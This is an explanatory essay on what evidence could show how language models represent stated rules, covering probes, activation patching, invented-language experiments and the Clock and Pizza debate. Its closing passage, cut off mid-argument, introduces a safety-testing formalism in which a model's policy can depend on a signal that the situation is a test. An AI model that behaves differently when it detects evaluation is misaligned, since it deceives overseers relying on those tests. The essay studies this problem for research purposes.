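# What evidence would show how language models represent rules stated in natural language

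## What a claim about the internal representation of a rule says

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A program produces a longer reply by repeatedly picking one, appending it to the passage and running the model again. People direct these models mostly with instructions in ordinary language. A user can write "answer with the first word of the list", add a list and get the first word back, although no programmer wrote a routine for picking first words.

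The correct answer shows that the instruction made a difference, but many internal processes could have produced it. The model might hold something close to the rule itself, with a place for the position and a procedure for finding the word there. It might also have responded to the word "first" in the way that usually goes with that word in its training text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, can test such possibilities by recording and altering a model's internal activity. They would naturally summarize a positive result by saying that the model "represents" the rule, but that phrase covers several claims of very different strength.

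### How a transformer processes an instruction

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind current AI assistants. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers that share a general design but have different weights. Weights are numbers that the model learns in training and that stay fixed when it reads new text. An activation is a vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position while processing a particular text.

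Typing an instruction into a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if the model represents the rule anywhere, it does so in its activations. Any general ability to act on such rules has to come from the weights.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between token positions: at each position it works out how much weight to give the other positions it can draw on, and adds up information from them in those proportions. A head at the end of a prompt can in this way fetch a word from the beginning of a list. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what is there. Both kinds of component add their output to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

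h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the components have added so far. Several processes can therefore contribute to the same answer, or counteract each other, in a single run.

In models that generate text, the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that position. If the instruction comes before the list, the activation at the full stop that ends the instruction cannot depend on any word in the list. The model therefore computes any information about the rule in that activation without using the words the rule applies to.

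Language models are usually trained in two stages. A base model has only been trained to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, often with human feedback as well. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) describes base models as able to solve new tasks from a few examples or prompts, but unable to follow arbitrary instructions without the second stage. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) called instruction following something "grafted onto" the model, and pointed out that slightly rewording a failed request often made it succeed. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still unclear whether the second stage gave the model a general way of handling rules or taught it cues that trigger abilities it already had.

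### The running example

The example throughout is a pair of rules, "answer with the first word of the list" and "answer with the last word of the list". For the list "lamp, river, coat", the correct answers are "lamp" and "coat". If the model is run once with each rule on the same list, any difference inside the model or in its output must come from the one word that differs between the rules.

Both are stated rules, meaning that the model gets them in words, without worked examples. An induced rule is one that the model must infer from examples in the prompt. If a prompt showed "door, sun, fish" with the answer "door", then "milk, road, ten" with the answer "milk", and then "lamp, river, coat" with no answer, a model could answer "lamp" without having been told to give the first word. The output would be the same as with a stated rule, but the model would have to continue a pattern instead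 of turning a description into an action. Evidence about one kind of rule therefore doesn't apply to the other without further argument, and much of the best internal evidence concerns induced rules.

### Conforming to a rule and representing it

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (Quine, 1970) gives the example of two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The two systems of rules allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys from both schools end up sounding alike. In Quine's terms, both systems "fit" every boy's speech because they describe it correctly, but each "guides" the speech of only half the boys, because a system guides speech only if it is among the causes of that speech.

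Yamada (2010) observes in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, because a rule can make the action depend on any condition that happens to be true at the time. The answer "coat" conforms to "answer with the last word", but also to "answer with the third word" and "answer with the alphabetically earliest word". Testing more lists would rule out some of these rules, but no list would distinguish two procedures that always give the same answer, such as counting forward to the end of the list and starting from the end.

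Quine accepted that a rule guides someone who knows it and can state it, but he was suspicious of the linguists' idea that speakers are guided by rules they can't put into words. His test helps little with a language model, because the rule is already in the prompt and a model that repeats it may only be copying. Still, anyone who claims that one of two equivalent systems of rules guides behavior must, as Quine demanded, say what the evidence is. He looked for that evidence in further dispositions to behave, but with artificial networks researchers can also look inside the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only the computational tractability of the available tools limits what researchers can observe and manipulate there.

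This access helps only if we know what to look for. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria from earlier work by Harding. In the example, the criteria concern an internal state R, perhaps an activation at the end of the instruction, and a property of the rule, namely which end of the list it selects.

- R bears information about that property, so it differs in a reliable way between first-word and last-word prompts.
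- The model uses this information to produce its answer.
- R can misrepresent the property. It could be in its "last" condition although the instruction said "first", and "coat" would then come out as an intelligible mistake.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that overlap with these: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Information" here has its technical sense of mutual information,

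I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. If half the prompts contain the first-word rule and half the last-word rule, the entropy of the rule is one bit. A state that always reveals which rule was in the prompt brings the remaining surprise to zero and so carries the full bit. The example also shows how low a bar this is. The input vector for the token "first" carries the full bit before the model has computed anything.

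The further conditions are needed because something can carry information about a thing without representing it. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A person who uses the map to find their way does nothing related to the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Yetman and Harding disagree on two points that affect how to interpret experiments. Yetman drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion because the same state can lead to reliable success or reliable failure, depending on the procedure that uses it. If a model had an accurate state for "first" but its later layers always went to the wrong end of the list, it would fail every time, yet the state would still be part of the explanation. Harding also defines representation relative to one task, whereas Yetman expects a real representation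 to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. A state that matters only when the model picks words from comma-separated lists can therefore qualify under Harding's definition but looks doubtful under Yetman's.

Some researchers have also accepted a much weaker standard. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong form of the assumption behind one popular method: a model represents a property if and only if a classifier can consistently predict that property from the model's internal vectors. The narrower terms "encoded" and "used" distinguish the standards. Information is encoded if an outside observer can recover it from activations, whether or not the model does anything with it. It is used if it is causally responsible for the output, which an intervention can show.

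### Four accounts of what happens inside

On the surface-cue account, the output depends on the words and forms in the prompt and on familiar continuations, and the rule's meaning plays no part. The crudest version would be a look-up table of inputs and their outputs. Yetman compares such a system to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot answer 13 × 12. A literal table is impractical for the running example, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows a trillion three-word lists. A more plausible version relies on looser associations. The token "first" might make certain attention heads favour whatever follows the start of a list, because the two often go together in ordinary text, and the token "last" might favour whatever stands just before the end. The model's general habits would also influence the answer. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026)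 examines whether instruction-tuned models can override a familiar task when an instruction conflicts with it, and connects this question to earlier findings that models rely on shortcuts that work for common cases and fail in controlled ones.

Some critics liken language models to fuzzy tables that sort inputs into buckets by shared features, so that an unfamiliar word such as "kitty" lands beside "kitten" because the two share letter pairs. Yetman replies that such buckets are plausibly learned representations of the input's features. That seems right, so the surface-cue account still involves internal states, but they represent how a rule is worded and not what it requires. "Answer with the opening word" should then put the model in a different internal state from "answer with the first word", even where both lead it to answer "lamp".

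The separate-skills account attributes more ability to the model. On this account, an instruction triggers one of many learned skills, each of which may be entirely reliable and may respond to any number of paraphrases. Picking the first item would be one skill and picking the last item another, each with its own attention heads and internal encoding. The model would have no shared format for rules, so the state that triggers picking the first word would have no component in common with the state for "answer with the first letter of the word", even though "first" means the same thing to an English speaker in both instructions. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) argues for a similar picture, in which models follow instructions by coordinating diverse linguistic skills rather than by using a universal mechanism.

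On the compact-digest account, the model compresses the instruction into a vector, and that vector selects how later layers process the input. In the example, the residual stream at the end of the instruction would hold one of two vectors before the list arrives. Attention heads at the end of the prompt would later use that vector to fetch either "lamp" or "coat". *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) calls such digests "instruction vectors" and describes them as circuit selectors. It contrasts this eager processing with just-in-time processing, in which the model would process the instruction only along with the query or after it. A digest can be opaque, and may work like a catalogue number, which is enough to fetch the right book but has no part that corresponds to the book's subject.

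Under the variable-binding account, the strongest of these claims, the model represents the parts of the rule as variables and applies an operation to whatever fills them. In the running example, the operation would be "return the word at position p", with p set to "first" or "last". The model would also bind each word in the list to its position, with "lamp" bound to the first, "river" to the second and "coat" to the last. These parts could change independently. Changing only p from "first" to "last" would change the answer from "lamp" to "coat". Binding "spoon" to the first position in place of "lamp" would change the answer under the first-word rule but not under the last-word rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report attention heads that appear to work with abstract variables in this way, though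 for rules inferred from examples rather than stated ones.

### Where the accounts can be true together

These accounts compete to explain how one model represents one rule, but each could easily be right about different rules. Models see many requests for the first item of something in training, so a dedicated skill for this would not be surprising. A model is less likely to have a ready-made skill for "Answer with the second word unless it names an animal", so following that rule on many kinds of lists would better support the variable-binding account.

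Even for a single rule, different layers may do different jobs. A digest that forms at the end of the instruction could select a group of later attention heads that bind words to positions and look up one of the words. If one direction in the digest vector stood for the end of the list and another for the kind of item wanted, the compact-digest and variable-binding accounts would both be true of the same activation. Because components add their outputs together, a surface cue can also support the same answer as a more elaborate mechanism. Researchers can distinguish the two only when they favour different words.

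Researchers could agree that a digest exists and still disagree about whether the states for "first" and "last" share a format with the states for other rules, and whether an experimenter can change the position while leaving the rest of the rule intact. A digest could just as well select among entirely separate skills.

### Five claims of increasing strength

The claim that a model represents the first-word rule means, at minimum, that the model encodes the rule, so that someone with access to the activations can tell which instruction the prompt contained. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A probe should succeed under all four accounts, because a trace of the token "first" is enough for it, so its success doesn't favour any of them.

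To show that the model uses the rule, the researcher has to intervene. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with one from another. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to shift the output. If an activation from a last-word run, inserted into a first-word run on the same list, changes the answer from "lamp" to "coat", then something in that activation affects the answer. The result doesn't show what that something is, because a copy of the token "last", a trigger for a skill, a digest and a variable could all have the same effect. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that changing a behaviour through an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

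A claim about structure is more specific because it includes a hypothesis about the parts. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements a computation when interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the computation's variables, given a suitable translation between the two. An interchange intervention tests this by replacing the value of one hypothesised variable with its value from another run and checking whether the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. For example, the new value might come from a run with the last-word rule and the list "door, sun, fish". If that value encodes only the position, the model should now answer the original prompt with "coat", the last word of its own list. The answer "fish" would mean that the swap carried over a finished answer.

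A pathway claim is that a particular circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections, carries the rule from the words of the instruction to the answer. A generality claim is that the finding holds for other rules, other wordings and other models. Yetman objects to tying representation to a single task, and so in effect requires some of this generality before the word "represents" applies.

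The claims are ordered only roughly by strength. A claim about structure presupposes that the model uses the information, and a claim about use presupposes that the information is there. A claim about the pathway presupposes use but not structure, since someone could trace an opaque summary of the rule all the way to the answer without finding any parts in it. Any of these claims can also be made about models in general, but showing that fifty models encode a rule would still be weak evidence of how they represent it.

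| Claim | In the running example | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the rule | Activations differ reliably between first-word and last-word prompts | A probe that succeeds on lists and wordings absent from its training | Whether the difference affects the answer |
| The model uses the rule | Changing the state turns "lamp" into "coat" | Activation patching or steering, with control interventions | Whether the state is a word trace, a trigger, a digest or a variable |
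| The rule has the structure the account describes | The position changes while the operation and the list stay as they were | Interchange interventions whose predicted outputs differ between accounts | Whether another structure predicts the same outputs |
| A given pathway carries the rule | Named components take the information from "first" to the choice of "lamp" | Interventions on individual components and the connections between them | Whether other routes do part of the work |
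| The finding holds for other rules and models | The same kind of state serves "second word" or "first letter", in several models | The same tests on new rules, wordings and models | Rules and models outside the test |

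## What behavioural tests with unfamiliar rules have shown

Researchers can test the surface-cue account without looking inside a model by giving it rules it should not be able to follow using cues alone. Familiar rules make this difficult. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) gave the model RoBERTa short sets of facts and rules in English, such as "Big people are rough", and asked whether a further statement was true. After training on tens of thousands of these puzzles, the model answered 99% of new ones correctly. Clark and colleagues left open whether it was reasoning, and the score could not show whether it was, because the same program had generated both the training puzzles and the new ones.

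A rule makes a more informative test if the model wasn't trained on it and the correct answer would be unlikely in ordinary text. A model that only continues familiar patterns should then answer incorrectly.

### Descriptions of languages that don't exist

In the preprint *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) built such rules from invented languages. They argue against a strong reading of "stochastic parrot", on which a model's behaviour is ultimately explained by which tokens tend to occur together and by similar surface patterns. This reading is close to the surface-cue account.

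Each prompt describes a language in plain English and asks the model to write in it or translate into it. The required output contains letter sequences, verb patterns or word forms that are rare or absent in real languages, so familiar patterns make ordinary English more likely. If the output moves towards the described language anyway, the description's content is the most likely cause. Zimmerman and colleagues present this as an existence argument, in which clear cases of such movement would refute the strong parrot view even if the models often make mistakes.

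The researchers tested four models in five conditions. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 are instruction-tuned, and the fourth model is a base version of Llama 3. They tested Qwen3 both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. They collected 50 independent outputs per rule in each condition. For nearly every rule, they wrote three prompts with the same content in different words and assigned them at random, to allow for the models' sensitivity to wording.

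The preprint covers seven prompts in three families. In the story family, the model has to write a story of about 20 sentences, and the prompts differ in the role they give to some rare letter pairs. In the double-verb family, it has to write English with an unnecessary verb in every clause. In the translation family, it has to apply 15 or more instructions to two short sentences. A second paper is meant to cover the remaining rules from a larger set.

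### Using letter pairs and merely seeing them

A model might produce strange output simply because the prompt contained strange material, since words in a prompt tend to recur in the reply. The story family tests this explanation with three kinds of prompt. The baseline prompt is a request for an ordinary English story. The "mention" prompt is also a request for an English story, but it contains a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and QT. The "use" prompt contains the same list, but it is a request for a story in a new language whose words are built from those pairs.

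If exposure to the list were enough, mention and use should raise the rate of these pairs by similar amounts. The rate is the share of all adjacent letter pairs in the output that come from the list. The table gives the median rate over 50 runs, first for the model's full output and then for the output after the researchers removed material outside the story. They did this for only three of the five conditions.

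| Model condition | Baseline, raw | Mention, raw | Use, raw | Mention, cleaned | Use, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.566 | 0.002 | 0.566 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.328 | 0.006 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.021 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0 | 0.042 | 0.396 | – | – |
| Llama 3, base | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | – | – |

Every one of GPT-4o's 50 use runs had a higher rate than every one of its 50 mention runs. Exposure also had some effect, since all the models produced slightly more of the rare pairs after a mention prompt than at baseline. But in the instruction-tuned models, this effect was far too small to explain the rates under the use prompt.

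The base Llama model is the exception. Its use outputs differed from its baseline outputs, but not reliably from its mention outputs (p = 0.23), so exposure could account for the few rare pairs it wrote. The experiment can't show whether instruction tuning makes the difference, because it doesn't compare any model with its own base version.

Cleaning the outputs affects the size of the effect. With thinking on, Qwen3 wrote long passages of English reasoning and often repeated the prompt, which explains why its rate was 0.076 before cleaning and 0.629 after. Cleaning doesn't explain the order of the conditions, which is the same in the raw outputs of all the instruction-tuned models.

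A more serious problem is that the mention and use prompts differ in more than the role of the list, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge, because one asks for English and the other for a new language. A model could have learned that a list of word parts after "new language" usually precedes strings made from those parts. That association would be looser than echoing but still a surface cue. Prompts that differed only in "use these letter pairs" and "avoid these letter pairs" would make a cleaner comparison. A copying error also left the mention condition with two different wordings instead of three. The researchers have rerun it but not yet published the analysis.

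The measure is also coarse. A random string of the listed pairs would score very well even if it told no story, so the rate is evidence that the model used the material as instructed, but hardly any evidence that it wrote in a language.

### Unrelated verbs

In the double-verb language, every clause contains an extra verb that ends in -qw and is irrelevant to the clause's meaning. "The dog ran sangqw home" would be a correct sentence. One version of the prompt describes the extra verb only as irrelevant. A stricter version adds that it should feel random and that the two verbs should not be closely related, synonymous or opposite in meaning.

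Zimmerman and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the word vectors of each marked verb and the verb nearest to it. This value is near 1 for words with similar uses and near 0 for unrelated ones. Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings, so ordinary usage tends to produce a high value. All five conditions produced some double verbs, and in all five the similarity was lower under the stricter prompt. The rule requires half of all verbs to be marked, but only some of the models came close to this, and the typical number of correctly marked verbs per run fell under the stricter prompt.

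This result is harder to attribute to words in the prompt, because the prompt names a relation between verbs but gives no examples, so the model has to choose the verbs itself. Still, the word "random" might make a model favour less predictable words in general, which would lower the similarity even if the model never compared the two verbs. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

### Translation, and the hardest rule

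The translation rules have answer keys, so it is possible to check whether a model got every part right. In the easier one, the model reads two sentences in an invented language A:

Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw.

They mean that Mary spoke to her mother and that Mary's mother smiled. Language A puts the verb last and marks the past with -qw. Language B puts the verb between subject and object and marks the past with -jx, while -qw marks the future. It describes relatives by a metaphor of time, so that a mother is "she-before" the person. The correct translation is:

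Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.

A model that copied the verb endings would have put both events in the future. The outputs in all five conditions were closer to the answer key than random strings were, and some conditions produced exact matches.

However, closeness to the key is weak evidence here, because the name "Mary" and both verb stems appear in the source sentences as well as in the answer. A model that copied the source unchanged would also beat a random string. Zimmerman and colleagues describe their prompts as free of example outputs, but this one contains a finished word of language B, "vfmqimqiJohn" for John's grandfather, and a model could form "pxmqiMary" from it by analogy. The rule is therefore mostly stated, but also induced to a small extent.

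The harder translation rule removes the overlap by writing the prompt's numbers as words, so a model can't assemble the answer from characters in the prompt. The prompt explains what each digit and punctuation mark means and asks for a translation of "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The first sentence becomes 354075608095!-, in which 0 separates words. "Her" is 354, from 3 for a pronoun, 5 for female and 4 for possession. "Mother's" is 756, "cat" is 8, and 95! combines the verb "to be", the past tense and a mark for positive emotion.

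On this harder translation, the researchers scored each output from 0 to 1 by the short character sequences it shared with the key. The median was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo 2 and Llama. GPT-4o and Qwen3 without thinking did better than random strings, while OLMo 2 and Llama showed no detectable sign of following the rule. OLMo 2 and Llama had beaten random strings on the easier translation, where copying helps, so much of that success may have come from copying.

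Qwen3 with thinking occasionally matched an answer key exactly. Copying and chance can't plausibly explain that, and it is the best evidence in the preprint that a model can apply many unfamiliar instructions together. But a model that writes out its steps can deal with one instruction at a time and reread what it wrote, so it could match the key without an internal state that holds the whole rule at once.

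In an exploratory comparison, how strange the output had to be seemed to matter more than the number of instructions. Most models did worse on the use prompt of the story family, which has one main requirement, than on the double-verb rules, which have two or three but allow mostly normal English. This ranking is uncertain because the measures differed between rules, but it fits the researchers' view that familiar patterns still constrain models that can act against them.

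### Whether the models had seen the answers

These results would mean little if the prompts and answers had been in the training data, so Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large text collections, some with more than four trillion tokens, for phrases from both. They found only one match, a paraphrase of one instruction in the digit language, which appeared at most four times in any collection. The examples they retrieved were about padding in embroidery files and the code for a space in email links.

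They then checked whether local word statistics could have produced the answers. For 12 variants of the translation prompts and partial answers, they looked up which token most often follows the same text in each collection. The most frequent token belonged to the correct continuation in only one case, and it never matched the continuation's first three characters.

A third check used tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer has long tokens for common sequences and breaks rare ones into small pieces. Across 13 tokenizers, the digit answer needed on average 2.9 times as many tokens per character as an English story, and a sample story in the rare letter pairs needed 2.6 times as many. Text in the double-verb language needed only 1.1 times as many, so it is not very unusual by this measure.

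The checks are limited because no one outside OpenAI can search GPT-4o's training data. During pilot tests, ChatGPT seemed to recall a fragment of a rule weeks later. Zimmerman and colleagues consider a leak into the main experiment very unlikely but can't exclude it. The checks also look for particular strings, but a model can know a kind of task without having seen the particular case. The rules are new, but people have written a great deal about invented languages, and a search of one of the collections for "constructed language" or its short form, "conlang", returned about 421,000 hits.

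The results are therefore strong evidence against a look-up table, echoing of the prompt or word-by-word continuation as a complete explanation. Looser cues, such as an association between the phrase "new language" and unusual spelling, could still contribute to the outputs, especially in the story family. The results also do little to decide between the other three accounts, since any of them could explain these outputs.

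### Separating explanations from examples

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, also used invented languages, but added a control to test whether a model uses stated rules or induces them from examples. Grammar books contain sample translations, so a model might learn from the samples and ignore the explanations. The researchers enciphered French and Latin to hide the words but keep the grammar regular. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same sentences to translate with a dictionary alone, with the dictionary and sample translations, or with the dictionary and the grammar excerpts that contained those samples.

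Average accuracy in translating into the invented languages was 0% with the dictionary, 1.8% with samples and 5.9% with grammar excerpts, rising to 9.5% when the model also reasoned step by step. On the simplest task, forming plural nouns, accuracy without reasoning was 0%, 11% and 41% respectively. The grammar excerpts clearly helped with simple rules, but helped much less when rules had to be combined. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 31% for plural masculine nouns with adjectives to 3% for feminine ones, which need one more change to the adjective. Accuracy on most of the complex rules was at or near zero.

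After further training on grammar derived from French, the model scored between 76 and 98% on French-derived rules in ciphers it had never seen, when it had the grammar excerpts and reasoned step by step. It scored 7% or less with samples in place of the excerpts, so it depended on the explanations and had not just memorized the ciphers. But it scored only between 0 and 3% on rules derived from Latin, which the training had left out. If training had improved a general ability to apply stated rules, some of the gain should have carried over. The results look more like a set of skills for particular kinds of grammar, as the separate-skills account would predict. However, Marmonier and colleagues also suspect that their training settings were partly to blame.

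### Changing one thing at a time

A minimal pair is a more direct test of whether a model responds to a rule. It consists of two prompts that differ in one respect that reverses the correct answer, such as "first" and "last" in the running example. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, used such pairs to train and test a small model that chooses among listed actions. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, in which case the action is "deny_out_of_window". The request is within the deadline in one prompt and past it in the other.

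The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sides right. This measure is sensible because a model that always released the payment would get half the prompts right but none of the pairs. The model got 30% of 150 new pairs right before training on such pairs, and 98.7% afterwards.

Even so, Rajput and colleagues decline to call this rule-following. Their pairs change the facts but keep the rule the same. The words "past the deadline" already suggest a denial, so a model could choose correctly without using the policy. They have not run the decisive control, which would keep the facts and change the policy so that only late requests should be paid. On 36 short questions about policies written by people, the model chose correctly half the time both before and after the training, which is another reason for caution.

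*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt redefines familiar facts, such as the order of arithmetic operations. If addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% on a comparison set to 41.2% on the altered problems, and one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Unless the old answers often happened to remain correct, the models must have applied some of the new rules, because a model that always recited would fail every problem whose answer the new rule changes. The paper therefore goes too far in presenting the results as definitive evidence that the models match patterns and recite what they know.

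### What a failure means

*Absurd World* (2026) reports failures where explicit rules contradict what models have learned to expect. It also cites earlier benchmarks in which models state a rule correctly and then break it. A wrong answer is therefore as ambiguous as a right one. Zimmerman and colleagues say that in their own work, a success is evidence of some abstract representation but does not show how the model implements it, while a failure may mean that the model lacked a representation of the rule or had trouble producing the required form.

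An experiment with easier answers can separate some of these possibilities. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use context stated in the prompt, rather than stated rules. A prompt might begin with a scene in a warehouse full of dried beans and end, up to about 128,000 tokens later, with a sentence saying that Riley "spilled the beans". The model then chose between the literal meaning and the idiomatic one, revealing a secret. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model to identify the opening scene, or left the scene out to see which meaning the model preferred by default.

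Where the scene contradicted that default, eight models identified the scene in 98.9 to 100% of cases but switched to the correct meaning in 80.6 to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gap, identifying the scene in 98.9% of cases and switching to the correct meaning in 80.6%. When He and colleagues asked it both questions in the same prompt, it identified every scene but still chose the correct meaning only 90 to 92% of the time. Each answer was a single letter, so difficulty producing the output can't explain the errors.

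## Why outputs alone cannot identify the mechanism

The experiments with invented languages counted against look-up tables and echoing, but several other explanations remain possible. More experiments of this kind would help only in part. They would reveal more of the function the model computes, which is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, by covering inputs that nobody has tested yet. But even the model's output for every possible input would not identify the algorithm it uses, because different algorithms can compute the same function.

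### Inputs nobody has tested

Suppose a model can receive only ten different questions and answers each with yes or no. A function assigns one answer to each question, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible functions. Testing six questions leaves four answers unknown, so 2^4 = 16 functions still fit. Each further test halves that number, and only one function remains after the tenth.

Testing a random sample of prompts supports a conclusion about the untested ones. If a model got 1% of first-word prompts wrong, its chance of answering all 300 randomly drawn prompts correctly would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore good evidence of an error rate below 1%, though only for prompts from the same source. If every list in that source had three words, the sample couldn't distinguish "answer with the last word" from "answer with the third word".

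### Different algorithms for the same function

Every prompt can be tested in a small version of the running example, where each list has three words from a vocabulary of ten, with repeats allowed. That gives 1,000 lists and, with two rules, 2,000 prompts. One program could store all 2,000 answers in a table and look up the answer to each prompt. Another could return the word at the start or the end of the list, depending on the rule. Both programs answer every prompt correctly, so their outputs on these prompts can't show which one is running.

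Processes with different internal workings can realise the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisation. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in comparing models with people, using the neuroscientist David Marr's terms. Two systems can agree at the computational level, because they solve the same task, but differ at the algorithmic level, because they use different representations and steps.

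To make "last" mean "second", an engineer would have to change one instruction in the procedure but 900 rows of the table (the second and third words are the same in the other 100 lists). The size of a complete table is evidence against a model using one, but this argument relies on what the model can store as well as on its outputs, and it doesn't help to choose between two compact algorithms.

Two models that match on every input tested so far may not match on every possible input, and the two cases are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute very differently, one with robust features and the other with brittle shortcuts. But a brittle shortcut must fail on some input, so those two models match only on the inputs tested so far.

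### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that training itself can produce different algorithms for the same function. The researchers trained small transformers to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. These networks were not language models and learned only this task. They used 59 numbers instead of 12, so there were only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, few enough to check every one.

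In both of the algorithms that Zhong and colleagues described, the network places each number a at a point on a circle,

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59,

where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add angles using their coordinates, the network has to multiply those coordinates, which attention makes possible. For example, cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.

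The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of any two numbers that add up to 4 lies on the line from 2 to 8. For 1 and 3 it lies towards 2, and for 7 and 9 it lies towards 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values but no multiplication. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints all fall in the centre although their sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still error-prone, and the networks compensated by combining several circles with different values of k.

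Either way, the network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. For a single circle, the scores are

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart a and b are. It shrinks all the scores for a pair by the same proportion, so the correct answer still has the highest score unless the factor is close to zero.

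Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only three circles left, this network's accuracy was 91.4%, while the standard network still got everything right. Both complete networks had perfect accuracy, so their answers alone would have shown no difference.

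A study that also recorded probabilities could have noticed that one network's scores depended on the distance between a and b. Recording more kinds of output can therefore narrow down the possible algorithms, although a different algorithm could always produce the same scores. The same problem can arise when studying part of a network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked one step of the Pizza algorithm by running the network's MLP on every possible input and listing the results. This established which function the MLP computes, but not how.

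A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that the networks learned two algorithms, arguing that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract one. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on one circle, and combining several circles singles out the sum. The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their waiting list differently.

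In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one supposedly using the Clock algorithm and the other the Pizza algorithm. They analysed all the neurons tuned to the same circle as a group. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. However, in a simpler network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, the points formed a doughnut-shaped surface that needed four dimensions, so networks trained on the same task still differed.

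The 2023 study is therefore no longer a secure example of training producing two algorithms. The logical point still holds, because the table and the procedure are enough to establish it. The dispute also shows that researchers have to decide which differences count as differences of mechanism. All sides agree on the networks' answers but disagree about what the activations mean and how finely to describe them.

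### A formal argument from safety testing

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the problem of untested inputs for alignment, which is roughly whether a model keeps to the intended norms in every situation. The paper introduces the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases in which different hypotheses about a model's alignment predict identical observations.

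A hypothesis θ determines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which is the probability of response a after conversation h, given a signal z about the situation. The signal could be a phrase that is more common in tests than in ordinary use. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

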